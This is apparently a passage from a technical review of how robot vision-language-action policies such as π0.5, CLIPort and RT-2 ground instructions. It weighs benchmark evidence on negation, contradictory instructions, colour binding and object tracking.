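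Changing the verb in an instruction can change the required movement while the objects stay the same. Chen and colleagues did this in Goal scenes and labelled 33 rollouts of π0.5. The policy never performed the newly instructed action. It did the source task in 27 rollouts and a different trained task in two, and it produced no coherent movement in the other four. When they replaced the object's name instead, π0.5 followed the new instruction fully or almost fully in 9 of 33 rollouts.

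Training on the Goal instructions does little to teach a policy verbs. Each of the ten instructions names a different combination of objects and places, so the policy can tell the tasks apart by the nouns alone. Using the verbs as well would not lower the training loss.

π0.5 may also have failed because it lacked the necessary skills. A new verb can call for a movement that no demonstration shows with that object, so a policy could understand the word and still be unable to act on it. The 27 repetitions of the source task show that the new verb seldom changed what π0.5 did, but not whether it could have performed the new movement.

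In three more rollouts, Chen and colleagues cut a two-part instruction down to its first part, and π0.5 still did the whole original task each time. Zhou and colleagues instead joined two instructions. Their policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but it failed when one sentence asked for both. They give no success rates for this example. Both results would make sense if an instruction selects a whole demonstrated behaviour, which the policy can't shorten or combine with another. But the joined task is also longer than either task alone, which makes it harder regardless of how the policy handles language.

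### Instructions about how to move

Park and colleagues distinguish instructions about what to do, such as "put the carrot on the plate", from instructions about how to do it, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end". They tested five policies on the second kind, using the WidowX tasks in SimplerEnv. Three of the policies were general-purpose, and the other two, InstructVLA and Lian and colleagues' LangForce, were designed to follow instructions better.

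Park and colleagues first collected episodes in which a policy had failed. A separate vision-language model used the video of each episode, with some help from the simulator's records, to write a correction of one or two sentences. When the researchers checked 50 of these corrections by hand, 44 matched what had gone wrong. They then reran each failed episode from the same starting state in three ways: with new random numbers and no correction, with the correction added to the instruction, and with a version that reversed the correction's advice.

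| Policy | Failed episodes | Succeeded on a plain retry | With the correction | With the reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 133 | 36.1% | 17.3% | 11.3% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 115 | 26.1% | 13.0% | 18.3% |
| QwenGR00T | 142 | 22.5% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| InstructVLA | 210 | 11.9% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| LangForce | 84 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 1.2% |

Every policy did best on the plain retry. The retry used fresh random numbers, though, whereas the corrected runs reused the ones that had already led to a failure, so this doesn't prove that the corrections were harmful. Comparing correct with reversed advice is fairer, since both used the original random numbers. The difference between them was not statistically significant for any single policy. Across all five, the correct advice led to 70 successes in 684 episodes and the reversed advice to 56, so the content of the advice helps little, if at all.

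Park and colleagues also had a vision-language model guide the robot during the task. When the model gave guidance only after detecting a failure, the change in success ranged from −4.2 to +2.1 points. When it issued a new instruction at every check, success fell by 11.8 to 17.4 points. Some of the guidance may have been wrong, so these results depend on the vision-language model as well as the policy.

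The labels in the training data are a suspected reason that policies fail to follow words about manner, such as which path to take or how to grip an object. A robot recording usually has one sentence for the whole episode, and that sentence names the task but not the path or the grip. A policy can't learn what words about manner mean from such labels, because they give no information about manner once the task is known.

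Researchers kept the demonstrations but replaced each one's single-sentence instruction with descriptions of how the robot moves in each segment. Policies trained further on these descriptions moved in the direction specified by a correction in about 84% of episodes, compared with about 53% for both the original policies and control policies given the same amount of further training on the original instructions. Chance is 50%. The descriptions clearly gave words about direction some effect on the arm's movement, but they did not consistently raise task success.

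The benchmark could explain this, since a robot can often complete the ordinary tasks without any advice. So Park and colleagues built SIMPLER-IN, a set of tasks that a robot can complete only by using advice about how to do them. In one, it must take a specified path around a transparent barrier. Others require it to grip a particular part of an object or put something down at a specified spot. None of the policies, including those with the new labels, completed these tasks reliably.

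An instruction can also imply how to move without describing it. For example, a robot should lift a full coffee pot more slowly than an empty one. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) made containers heavier in 23 LIBERO tasks and signalled the change in either the instruction or the image. Most of the six policies lifted the heavier objects much as they had lifted the originals, and success rates fell. In one trial, SmolVLA left the pot tilted on the stove even though the instruction said the pot was full of coffee.

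Three policies did change their movements, but none lifted heavier objects more slowly, as a person would. Xu attributes the changes to the new words or pixels rather than to the weight. A policy can't learn the connection from LIBERO's demonstrations, because the simulator calculates each object's mass from its size at a single density, so two containers of the same size always weigh the same, whatever is supposed to be in them.

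A policy can therefore fail to respond to advice about manner and still correctly identify the objects and places in its instructions. For example, it could take the right carrot to the right plate even if it cannot interpret "by its green end". Conversely, a policy that moves left when it reads "left" may still be unable to identify which object to pick up.

### Told not to do the task

When Grant and colleagues put "do not" in front of the instruction, π0.5 still completed the forbidden task in 29 of 30 trials (96.7%), compared with 86.7% with the ordinary instruction in the same experiment. The difference is only three trials, so it doesn't suggest that the negation made the policy more likely to do the task.

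They conclude that π0.5 "does not follow the meaning of instructions". That conclusion is too broad for a test of one construction, and they acknowledge that their altered prompts were very basic. A policy that ignores the sentence and does the scene's usual task would get the same score as one that picks out "bowl" and "plate" and finds the matching task, but has never learned what "not" does. Running the test in Goal scenes would distinguish the two, because a policy that ignores the sentence would rarely pick the forbidden task there.

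Ordinary training data can easily produce the second kind of policy. Demonstrations show a person doing what the instruction says, so negated instructions would not normally appear among them. For a lookup policy, the nearest training instruction to "do not put the bowl on the plate" is almost certainly "put the bowl on the plate".

### Instructions that contradict the scene

*Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ICBench, a benchmark of instructions that don't fit the scene. The team changed a few words in each of 30 LIBERO instructions, left the scene unchanged and ran 50 rollouts per task. The simulator still checked the original goal, so a high score means the robot did the original task despite the changed instruction.

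On Spatial and Object, no policy's score fell below 88.2% with any kind of contradiction. The table shows the scores on Goal.

| Change | Example | π0 | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Wrong attribute for the object | "white bowl" when the only bowls are black | 90.2% | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| Wrong attribute for the destination | "black plate" when no plate is black | 84.4% | 90.4% | 98.2% |
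| Both | "white bowl" and "black plate" | 88.2% | 94.2% | 98.4% |
| Impossible position | Wine bottle "under the cabinet" | 76.4% | 93.6% | 90.2% |

Zhang and colleagues call this "linguistic blindness" and infer from barely changed scores that language plays a minimal role. The Goal results rule that out for OpenVLA-OFT, which completes only about one Goal trial in ten without text. To reach 98.4% with "white bowl" and "black plate", it must have ignored the colours and used the rest of the sentence to choose among the ten tasks.

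Changing the object's name has a very different effect. In Grant and colleagues' Goal tests, a wrong name lowered X-VLA's success at the original task from 94% to between 4 and 10%, and GR00T N1.5's from 97% to zero. Zhang and colleagues tested different policies, so the comparison is indirect. But it fits the idea that policies learn the words that distinguish the trained tasks and ignore the rest, since no two Goal tasks differ only in the colour of a bowl.

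Many of the contradictions are also mild. If someone asks for the white bowl and there is only a black one, a helpful person might hand over the black one, or at least assume the speaker made a mistake. Asking would be better, but taking the only bowl is not absurd. The impossible positions are a fairer test of whether a robot refrains when it should, because no interpretation of "under the cabinet" makes it right to put the bottle on top.

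On ICBench, Zhang and colleagues measure grounding by subtracting a policy's success rate with contradictory instructions from its success rate with ordinary ones. A policy scores high if it stops because it detects the contradiction, but also if it fails because the wording is unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues interpret π0's larger drops as slightly stronger grounding. But π0 also lost 33 points in Fei and colleagues' test, where the rewritten instructions still described the right task, so its drops on ICBench could come from the same sensitivity to wording.

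The problem recurs in the paper's trial with a physical arm. π0 had learned to put a blue cube in an open drawer, and it frequently did so even when the instruction named a colour that wasn't there or an impossible position, though the paper gives no counts. With the proposed remedy, a change to the model's attention at run time, the arm hovered or closed its gripper on nothing. The paper counts these outcomes as "deserved failures". The cube stayed out of the drawer, but a confused policy would also be expected to hover and miss grasps.

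### Objects that are not there

An instruction can also become impossible when the scene changes. Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, then told a policy to put the salad dressing in the basket. The arm reached to where the bottle usually stood and closed on empty air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the arm grasped the can.

This demonstration covers one task and gives no success rates, so it establishes that the failure can happen but not how often. Grasping the soup shows that the policy didn't check the object's identity before acting. When the policy reached for the empty spot, there was no object there to see, so it must have inferred the position from the rest of the scene or remembered it from training.

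Neither outcome shows that the policy ignored the words "salad dressing". It may have used them to select the salad-dressing task, whose demonstrations always end with a grasp at that spot. It could equally have recognized the task from the other groceries, without using the text.

### The missing option to refuse

A person given an impossible instruction can say so, ask a question or do nothing. The policies in these tests output only movements. A policy can keep the arm still by outputting zero movement, but the LIBERO demonstrations include no examples of this as a response to an impossible instruction, since each one ends with the task completed.

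When such a policy carries on, it may have misunderstood the instruction, or it may have detected the problem but not learned how to respond. Grant and colleagues' finding that the models' internal values distinguish ordinary prompts from altered ones makes the second explanation more plausible but doesn't establish it, because a network can encode a difference in wording without representing that the request is impossible.

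Training could give the policy a way to decline impossible instructions, either through recordings in which the robot stays still or through a text output such as "there is no white bowl". These examples would need to be varied, because if every impossible instruction in the data contained the word "white", the policy could learn to decline any instruction containing that word, even when there was a white bowl to pick up.

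For policies without this training, a possible version of the request is more informative than the impossible one. An evaluator could put a white bowl beside the black one and ask for each in turn. A policy that picks the right bowl both times can use the colour, so if it takes the black bowl when the white one is missing, it probably never learned to refuse. A policy that takes the black bowl both times has a grounding error.

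## Errors of colour, object and spatial relation, from CLIPort to RT-2 and after

To put the red block in the blue bowl, a robot has to attach "red" to the block and "blue" to the bowl. Researchers call this binding. It also covers relations such as "left of the bowl" and "right of the bowl", which share most of their words but refer to different places. A policy can respond to every word in an instruction and still bind the words wrongly, which is a grounding error rather than blindness to the instruction.

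### How a model can know the words and still mix them up

A network that registers only which features are present reduces a picture of a red block and a blue bowl to the list "red, blue, block, bowl". A picture of a blue block and a red bowl gives the same list. The sentences describing the two pictures do too, so the network can't match each sentence to its picture. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, describes this failure in vision-language models, which may accept the caption "a blue cube and a red sphere" for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere.

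*ActionLens* (2026) measures a similar mistake in models that answer questions about videos. Each question has four possible answers, and one of the three wrong ones is an action that a different person in the video performs. If the models picked wrong answers at random, they would choose that one in a third of their mistakes. The actual share was 53.4% for VideoLLaMA3-7B and 43.1% for the larger InternVL3.5-38B. In many of those cases, the model had probably detected the action but attributed it to the wrong person.

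Binding errors are different from failing to recognise an object at all, and from reaching for the right object and fumbling it.

### CLIPort's seen and unseen colours

CLIPort has two streams, and only the semantic (or "what") stream receives text. CLIP's text encoder compresses the whole instruction into a single vector of 1,024 numbers, and the network multiplies the image features at every position by the same version of that vector. The parts that choose where to pick up and where to put down both receive this vector, so it has to preserve which colour goes with which object.

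The designers tested this in simulation by withholding some colours and objects from training. Yellow, brown, grey and cyan appeared only in the "seen" tests, orange, purple, pink and white only in the "unseen" ones, and red, green and blue in both. Of 56 household objects, they used 37 for training and kept 19 for the unseen tests. The table gives scores out of 100, with partial credit, for policies that learned one task from 1,000 demonstrations. The baseline is the spatial stream alone, which gets no instruction.

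| Task | Seen: no text | Seen: CLIPort | Unseen: no text | Unseen: CLIPort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put coloured blocks in coloured bowls | 64.7 | 100 | 18.7 | 25.0 |
| Pack boxes of two named colours | 52.4 | 98.2 | 54.1 | 71.5 |
| Stack a pyramid of coloured blocks | 4.5 | 98.8 | 5.8 | 41.3 |
| Pack named objects in order | 46.3 | 96.2 | 37.3 | 71.9 |
| Pack all objects of a named kind | 59.9 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 81.5 |

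The perfect score for blocks and bowls in seen colours is good evidence of binding. The simulator chose the colours at random and added blocks and bowls of other colours as distractors, so a policy had to match each colour to the right object.

With new colours, the score for the same task was only slightly above the score without text. The policy probably couldn't connect the word "pink" with pink things on the table. This differs from a binding failure, because the policy had already learned to pair colours with blocks and bowls. A further experiment supports the view that the new colour words were the problem. A policy trained on all ten tasks scored 45.8 on blocks and bowls in unseen colours, but 75.7 when the other nine tasks included those colours. Increasing the number of demonstrations in the old colours from 100 to 1,000 lowered the single-task policy's score on new colours from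 37.3 to 25.0.

*CLIPORT* also reports that the system struggles with relations among several objects. In one task, the policy had to fit shapes into a kit, following instructions such as "the middle square hole". The policy trained on all ten tasks scored 52.4 with seen colours and 25.4 with unseen ones, while the baseline without text scored 29.6 and 28.4. The shapes were new in both tests and had to fit precisely, so it isn't clear how many of these failures come from misunderstanding "middle".

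On a physical arm, the designers found a binding problem that came from the training data. The only demonstration with yellow blocks showed them going into a blue bowl, and the policy then struggled to put yellow blocks in bowls of any other colour. One or two demonstrations of a coloured block going into different bowls were enough to make the policy use the instruction, as the theory would predict. Given an instruction with the invented noun "dax", the policy picked the object most familiar from training.

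### RT-2's unseen objects and symbols

CLIPort got its knowledge of words from CLIP, whose weights stayed fixed during training. To make RT-2, Brohan and colleagues instead trained a whole vision-language model to produce actions, then tested whether what it had learned from the web still influenced the robot's actions. Their robot data came from 13 robots that worked in an office kitchen over 17 months. They compared RT-2 with RT-1, a 35-million-parameter policy that learned from the same robot data but did not start from a vision-language model. The table gives success rates on physical robots.

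| Test | Example | RT-1 | RT-2, 55 billion parameters | RT-2, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | – | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| Unseen objects, easy | "pick banana" | 31% | 70% | 84% |
| Unseen objects, hard | "pick chew toy" | 43% | 62% | 76% |
| Symbols | "push coke can on top of heart" | 16% | 82% | 36% |
| Colours and other languages | "move apple to cup with same color" | 28% | 58% | 35% |

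RT-2 did no better than RT-1 on the trained tasks but much better on new objects, so better motor control alone can't explain the difference. The improvement seems to come mainly from the vision-language training. A 5-billion-parameter version trained from random weights had an average success rate of 9% over unseen objects, backgrounds and environments, compared with 42% when training started from the vision-language model. Continuing to train on web data alongside the robot data raised that 42% only to 44%, but raised the largest version's average from 52% to 63%.

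The 12-billion-parameter version's lead on unseen objects should be treated with some caution, because its vision-language model had already trained on robot images for high-level planning. Some of those images may have resembled the test scenes, though they were not paired with robot movements.

These tests give much more evidence about nouns and symbols than about binding. The colour score covers eight instructions, each run five times. Only three are English instructions about matching colours. The other five are wholly or partly in Spanish, German or French, so a failure on one of them could come from the colour or the translation. If there were two cups on the table, a robot that always took the apple to a random cup would succeed half the time, and the 58% success rate over 40 trials is too close to 50% to rule out random choice.

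Brohan and colleagues don't report a separate score for spatial relations. They describe RT-2 picking the object closest to another one, and choosing the bag that is about to fall off the table, but give no success rates for these examples.

RT-2's reported failures mostly involve movement. It did poorly at grasping objects by a particular part, such as the handle, at motions absent from the robot data, such as wiping, and at precise work, such as folding a towel. It also struggled when an instruction required several steps of reasoning. In another setting, where the robot pushes objects around a table, a smaller version of RT-2 went to the correct object first but could not control it, and a pen, for example, rolled off the table.

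### A worked example with two blocks and two bowls

To see what score would show binding, suppose there is a red block, a blue block, a red bowl and a blue bowl on a table. The robot gets four instructions equally often, one for each combination of block and bowl. If the instruction is to put the red block in the blue bowl and the robot puts some block in some bowl, there are four possible outcomes:

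- The red block is in the blue bowl, which is correct.
- The blue block is in the blue bowl, so the robot chose the wrong object.
- The red block is in the red bowl, so it chose the wrong destination.
- The blue block is in the red bowl, so it swapped the colours.

The next table shows how often policies with a perfect grip would succeed if they used only part of the instruction and guessed the rest.

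| What the policy uses | Instructions with two colours | Instructions with one colour | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the nouns | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Only the colours, in order | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| The nouns and the block's colour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All the words, but not which colour goes with which noun | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| All the words, correctly bound | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The policy in the second row moves any red object to any blue one. When both objects are red, it moves one to the other, which is correct if it happens to move the block.

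The fourth row matters most, because a policy that doesn't link each colour to its object can score 75%. It treats "red block, blue bowl" and "blue block, red bowl" as the same request, so its success rates on those two instructions can't add up to more than 100%. It can reach 100% on each of the other two, which use only one colour. A score clearly above 75% over all four instructions therefore shows that the policy uses the pairing.

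Two-colour instructions alone are not enough to test whether a policy reads the bowl's colour. A policy could learn to put each block in the bowl of the other colour, much as CLIPort put yellow blocks in blue bowls. It would score 100% on two-colour instructions while ignoring the bowl's colour in the text, and 0% on instructions that name the same colour for block and bowl.

A lower score doesn't prove that binding has failed. If a policy binds perfectly but drops the block in 40% of trials, it scores 60%, below a dexterous policy that can't bind. Counting drops and colour swaps separately reveals the difference, because the clumsy policy almost never swaps colours, whereas the dexterous one does so in half of the two-colour trials. To check whether the robot can see and handle the objects, an evaluator could remove the blue block and the red bowl and repeat the instruction. A policy that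 succeeds only after they are removed can handle the remaining objects but has trouble choosing the right ones.

Relations can be tested in the same way. Jiang and colleagues reverse "green on yellow" to "yellow on green", so both instructions contain the same words. No one seems to have published a count of swapped colours or reversed relations for a robot policy yet, comparable to the one ActionLens gives for video models, though the newer robot tests do separate choosing the target from completing the task.

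### The right object, but a failed task

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, expanded the set of WidowX tasks in SimplerEnv to 50. For each trial, they recorded whether the gripper ever came close to the correct object, whether it grasped that object, and whether the robot completed the task. They call the first measure "intention". The table gives the results for a fine-tuned π0.

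| Test | Came close to the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.0% | 77.8% | 47.6% |
| Appearance instead of name ("a purple object" for an eggplant) | 95.5% | 56.3% | 43.1% |
| Negated mention of an irrelevant object | 71.9% | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| Extra objects in the scene | 82.9% | 61.1% | 25.2% |
| Indirect description ("rabbit's favorite vegetables" for a carrot) | 89.5% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
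| Indirect description and extra objects | 38.9% | 17.2% | 10.6% |

Averaged over all categories, this policy came close to the right object in 84.5% of trials and completed the task in 30.4%. Two other policies built on vision-language models, Magma and SpatialVLA, show a similar gap. Fang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vision-language model gives a policy a general sense of what to do, and that the main difficulty is carrying it out.

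I think this overstates the policies' understanding. The original scenes contain only the object to move and its destination, so a policy needs hardly any language to approach the right one. The measure also credits a gripper that passes near the correct object on its way to something else. In the original tasks, the gripper failed to come close to the right object in only about 2% of the failures. With an indirect description and extra objects, the share is 68%. LIBERO-CF found a similarly high share for π0 in scenes that contain a familiar object as well as the named one.

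Two of the hardest cases look like binding errors. When the instruction named orange juice and an orange was also on the table, all the policies often moved the wrong object, as one would expect if they matched "orange" to the fruit. The rabbit description caused few such errors until a toy bunny was added to the scene, when wrong-object attempts rose sharply, especially for the fine-tuned π0. Some of these may have been accidental bumps, because the count includes any trial in which the robot moved the wrong object.

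The negated instructions mention an object that the robot should leave alone. π0 came close to the right object in 71.9% of trials with these instructions, compared with 95.9% on the same tasks without the negation. Attaching "not" to the correct noun is also a form of binding. But the extra words alone may have caused the drop, so it doesn't show how often the policy approached the forbidden object.

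*Pointing-VLA* (2026) reports failures that have little to do with language. On a physical arm, π0.5 had to pick up a white object and stand it on a tray, and it failed 71 of 150 trials. It failed to grasp and lift the object in 47 of those, failed while carrying it in 8, and reached the tray but did not release the object upright in 13. The other 3 were uncertain. It succeeded more often with a red or yellow cylinder nearby than with no distractor, so confusion between objects is an unlikely cause.

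### Similar objects and spatial descriptions

When the objects look alike, choosing the correct one becomes a larger problem than moving it. *SPARC* (2026) describes a test on a cluttered physical table, where the robot had to move one of several similar objects to a given place. An ordinary VLA, trained on 250 demonstrations of ten tasks, reached for the correct object in 21% of trials and succeeded in 9%. In 87% of its failures, it had not reached for the correct object. A version that also learned to describe its path in words before moving reached for the correct object in 64% of trials and succeeded in 31%. Once the arm had gone to the correct object, the two policies finished the task about equally often (43% and 48%), so nearly all of the improvement came from choosing the correct object more often.

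*Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) tested binding more directly by leaving some combinations of object and concept out of the training instructions. For example, some demonstrations came with instructions about an upside-down striped cup. Others showed the robot moving an upside-down white cup, but the instruction mentioned only "a white cup". In the test, the robot saw one upright and one upside-down white cup and had to take the upside-down one. This instruction combined an object and a concept in a new way, though the robot had met both, and the movement, in training.

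Three policies completed all 900 trials on a physical arm. They succeeded in 67.5% to 73.3% of trials with familiar pairings and 40.7% to 52.0% of trials with withheld ones. In a matched subset of the withheld scenes, the instruction asked for the same movement without the spatial description. Success there rose by 28.3 to 40.0 percentage points, to between 81.7% and 89.2%, so the arm could do most of these movements.

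Success rates varied widely between tasks. In the counting task, which could require leaving exactly two objects in the bowl, all three policies failed every trial with a withheld pairing, nearly always by not acting. Excluding that task raises the range of average success rates from 40.7%–52.0% to 48.8%–62.4%. In the other tasks, the policies failed mostly by choosing the wrong object or producing the wrong arrangement.

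The direct instructions had the advantage of being both simpler and similar to those the policies were trained on. The gap remained when Tien-Smith and colleagues reworded both kinds of instruction, but a lookup policy can also tolerate new wording.

In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran simulated household tasks with descriptions such as "the second tool from the left". One test reversed the spatial relation from training in new layouts, and the other asked for a different object in a training layout. They also gave some policies a camera image with a dot on the correct target, computed from the simulator's data, so that these policies didn't have to work out which object the words meant.

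| Test | Moved towards the right target | Completed the task | Committed to a wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layout, reversed relation | 41.6% | 27.9% | 38.2% |
| The same, with a dot | 60.3% | 44.8% | – |
| Training layout, different target | 16.1% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| The same, with a dot | 38.0% | 24.9% | 43.9% |

In new layouts, the policy without a dot chose the wrong object almost as often as the right one. A policy that understood none of the relations and guessed between two candidates would do about the same. In training layouts, the policy without a dot did far worse than guessing. Poor binding alone would not explain this, so something must have pulled it towards the wrong object. In one failed trial, the instruction asked for the largest food item, but the arm went to the bag of chips it had learned to reach for in that scene.

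The main kind of failure differed between tasks. When placing a carving knife, the policy moved towards the right target in 70.8% of trials but completed the task in only 29.2%, so most of its failures were in execution. When placing a bowl, it moved towards the right target in 15.0% of trials, completed the task in 15.0%, and committed to a wrong target in 77.5%.

Some of these errors begin before robot training. Qwen3.5-4B, the vision-language model inside the policy, pointed to the right target in these tasks only 38.6% of the time. Using its guesses for the dots still raised the share of trials in new layouts in which the robot moved towards the right target from 41.6% to 48.8%. Larger models understand space better. GPT-6 Astra answered 82.1% of the benchmark's single-image questions correctly, against 46.8% for Qwen3.5-4B. The model taken out of the released π0.5 got 0.9%, far below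 the 25% expected from guessing. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, so that score probably reflects a lost ability to answer in the required form and is weak evidence of what the model knows about space.

Even when the dot marked the correct object, the policy committed to a wrong target in 43.9% of trials in the training layouts. Following the dot should have made binding unnecessary, but during training the dot had always marked the object that the layout already predicted, so the policy could fit its demonstrations without relying on either the dot or the words.

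## What the robot does when it does not follow the instruction

Chen and colleagues labelled 381 rollouts of π0.5 in altered LIBERO tasks to find out whether the policy, when it failed a counterfactual instruction, did the source task, did another task it knew, or moved the arm aimlessly. A success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures.

### Labelling 381 rollouts

In Goal, Long and Spatial scenes, the instruction was altered, for example by changing the object or the destination. In Object scenes, the instruction stayed the same but the objects were moved. An annotator then compared each rollout with the source task, the task the altered version required, and the other demonstrated tasks.

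The annotator chose from seven labels: the robot did the source task clearly or approximately, followed the change clearly or approximately, did another trained task, combined pieces of several behaviours, or failed without any coherent movement. The table merges the clear and approximate versions.

| Suite | Rollouts | Source task | Another trained task | Mixture | Correct or nearly so | No coherent movement |
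|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 120 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Long | 72 | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Object | 69 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Spatial | 120 | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |
| All | 381 | 200 (52%) | 59 (15%) | 5 (1%) | 101 (27%) | 16 (4%) |

π0.5 did something familiar in 69% of the rollouts, including the mixtures. When it failed, it usually performed the wrong task competently.

The percentages depend heavily on which changes the researchers chose. After two kinds of change, a 10 cm shift of the target in Object and a reworded location in Spatial, the familiar behaviour can still be correct. These two kinds account for 72 of the 101 correct rollouts. Without them, the robot shows the familiar behaviour in 87% of the remaining 291 rollouts and the correct behaviour in only 10%. Neither set of figures is an estimate of how often π0.5 would do the wrong task in ordinary use.

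### Can the labels be trusted?

A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the rollouts. On the main distinction, whether the robot did something familiar or followed the change, the two annotators agreed 90.6% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because most rollouts fall on one side. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, about 58%. Kappa is 0.78, which means the annotators achieved a little over three quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa was only 0.61 on the seven detailed labels, so the broad finding is more reliable than any claim that depends on finer distinctions, such as whether the robot was "clearly" or "approximately" doing the source task.

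Both annotators had to know the source task to use the labels, which could have made them more likely to see it in the robot's behavior. Two automatic checks suggest that this didn't matter much. The first is the simulator's success check for the source task. It passed in about 54 of 117 Goal rollouts with changed instructions, and the annotator had labelled 52 of those 117 as the source task. In Spatial scenes with a new destination, the check passed in 29 of 30 rollouts, and the annotator had labelled all 30 as the source task.

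For the second check, Chen and colleagues looked for the most similar demonstration to each of the 99 Goal rollouts labelled as the source task or another trained task. They compared the movements of the arm and the objects, allowing for differences in speed. In 87 cases, the closest demonstration came from the task the annotator had named. This supports the annotator's choice of task, but it is weaker evidence that the behaviour was familiar in the first place, because even a new movement has a closest demonstration.

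The 381 rollouts also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because repeated runs of one set-up will often turn out alike. The 117 rollouts that both annotators labelled were the first from each altered set-up, so the 381 come from 117 set-ups, about three runs each.

### On Goal, the words often select another task

Because the Goal tasks share a scene, a text-blind policy would carry on as before when only the sentence changed. π0.5 often switched to a different trained task instead, and it did so more often when more of the sentence had changed:

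| Change to a Goal instruction | Rollouts | Source task | Another trained task | Correct or nearly so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| Object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Two or more of these | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 |

The lookup model predicts this pattern, since a sentence with several new words is more likely to be closest to some other training instruction. The words evidently changed what the robot did, but it usually did not do the task they described.

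The robot stayed with the source task in 55 of 120 rollouts, far more than the one in ten expected without text. Even these rollouts are therefore evidence that the policy was not ignoring its instructions here.

Alternatively, the policy may process the new request correctly but lack the movement for it, and so fall back on the closest thing it can do. The labels can't rule this out. For a similar reason, Chen and colleagues use the term "retrieval-like" to mean only that the behaviour matches a demonstrated one, whatever the mechanism.

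### On Long and Spatial, the source task mostly persists

When the instruction changed the destination, π0.5 kept doing the source task in all 30 rollouts on Spatial and 29 of 30 on Long, but in only 6 of 21 on Goal. When the instruction changed the object, it kept doing the source task in 24 of 30 rollouts on Spatial, 24 of 30 on Long and 12 of 33 on Goal. All of these rollouts used the same network.

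The persistence on Spatial and Long could come from the scene or from the words that the altered instruction shared with the original. To help distinguish these, Chen and colleagues replaced the whole instruction in 12 Long rollouts with one from a different task. π0.5 did the source task in only 3 of them. It did another trained task in 2, followed the new instruction in 2, produced a mixture in 4 and failed to move coherently in 1. In one of the mixtures, it completed a segment of one trained task and then began a segment of another, although the instruction asked for a different combination of objects. The text therefore seems to have some influence even when the scene is enough to identify the task, though 12 rollouts is very few.

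Most of the correct rollouts on Spatial (47 of 51) came from the reworded locations, so they say little about language.

In the same 381 tests, GR00T-N1.7 did something familiar in 73%, followed the change in 14% and failed to move coherently in 13%. On Long, it did something familiar in 70 of 72 rollouts. On Goal, it followed the change only once in 120 rollouts and produced no coherent movement in 33, so its failures there were less coherent than π0.5's. The published figures for GR00T-N1.7 don't separate familiar behavior into the source task and other trained tasks, so the evidence for switching between tasks on Goal comes from π0.5 alone.

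### Choosing an object and tracking it

The Object tests keep the instruction fixed and instead check whether the arm goes to a memorized place or to an object it can see. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 with three changes.

In the first test, researchers moved the named object by 10 cm. The arm followed it to its new position correctly or nearly correctly in 25 of 30 rollouts, and no rollout received a source-task label.

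Second, they swapped the positions of the named object and another object in the scene. In 25 of 30 rollouts, the arm reached for the object that was now in the named object's usual place. It reached for the named object in its new place in only 3.

The third test combined the two. The researchers put another object in the named object's usual place, then shifted that replacement by 10 cm. In all 9 rollouts, the arm moved to the replacement's new position and picked it up.

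Together, these results show that π0.5 used vision to guide its hand but not to check that the object was the one in the instruction, two steps that a success rate does not distinguish. Without vision, it would have closed the gripper 10 cm away from any object. It may approach the usual area and then home in on whatever object is there.

That would also explain why, in the salad-dressing demonstrations by Zhou and colleagues, the arm took the soup that replaced the bottle, and why its gripper closed on empty air when there was no object nearby to move toward.

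Like other swap tests, the combined test can't show whether the scene or the sentence made π0.5 choose the usual area. It also had only nine rollouts, so even a perfect record would be consistent with a true rate of around 70%.

### Does the arm replay a fixed position?

Two earlier studies interpreted failures with moved objects as signs that the policies had memorized positions. Zhou and colleagues report that the arm goes to the object's original location even when the object has moved only slightly, and conclude that the policy doesn't locate objects at all. In their tests, success fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 once the object had moved more than 0.2 units, and for π0.5 at roughly 0.4 units. Fei and colleagues found that several policies handled extra objects in the scene well but did much worse when the target itself moved, which they call positional bias.

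*Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, by Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, offers a useful comparison: a program that really does replay a fixed position. It looks up where the target usually stands and grasps there without using a camera. The researchers then moved its grasping point away from the target. On one Object task, it succeeded in all 10 trials with no offset, 9 with an offset of 1 cm, 5 with 2 cm, and none with 4 cm or 8 cm. On a second task, it was less reliable even with no offset, and it also failed every trial at 4 cm or more.

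| Source | Policy | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allada and colleagues | Fixed-position program | Grasping point off by 4 cm | 0 of 20 |
| Chen and colleagues | π0.5 | Target moved 10 cm | 25 of 30 correct or nearly so |
| Chen and colleagues | π0.5 | Two positions exchanged | 9.4% to 46.6%, depending on the suite |
| Chen and colleagues | GR00T-N1.7 | Two positions exchanged | 0.0% to 2.2%, depending on the suite |
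| Zhou and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0 | Target moved more than 0.2 units | 0% |
| Fei and colleagues | π0 | Objects added, or target moved and turned | 94.2% → 70.4% |
| Fei and colleagues | OpenVLA | Objects added, or target moved and turned | 76.5% → 31.6% |

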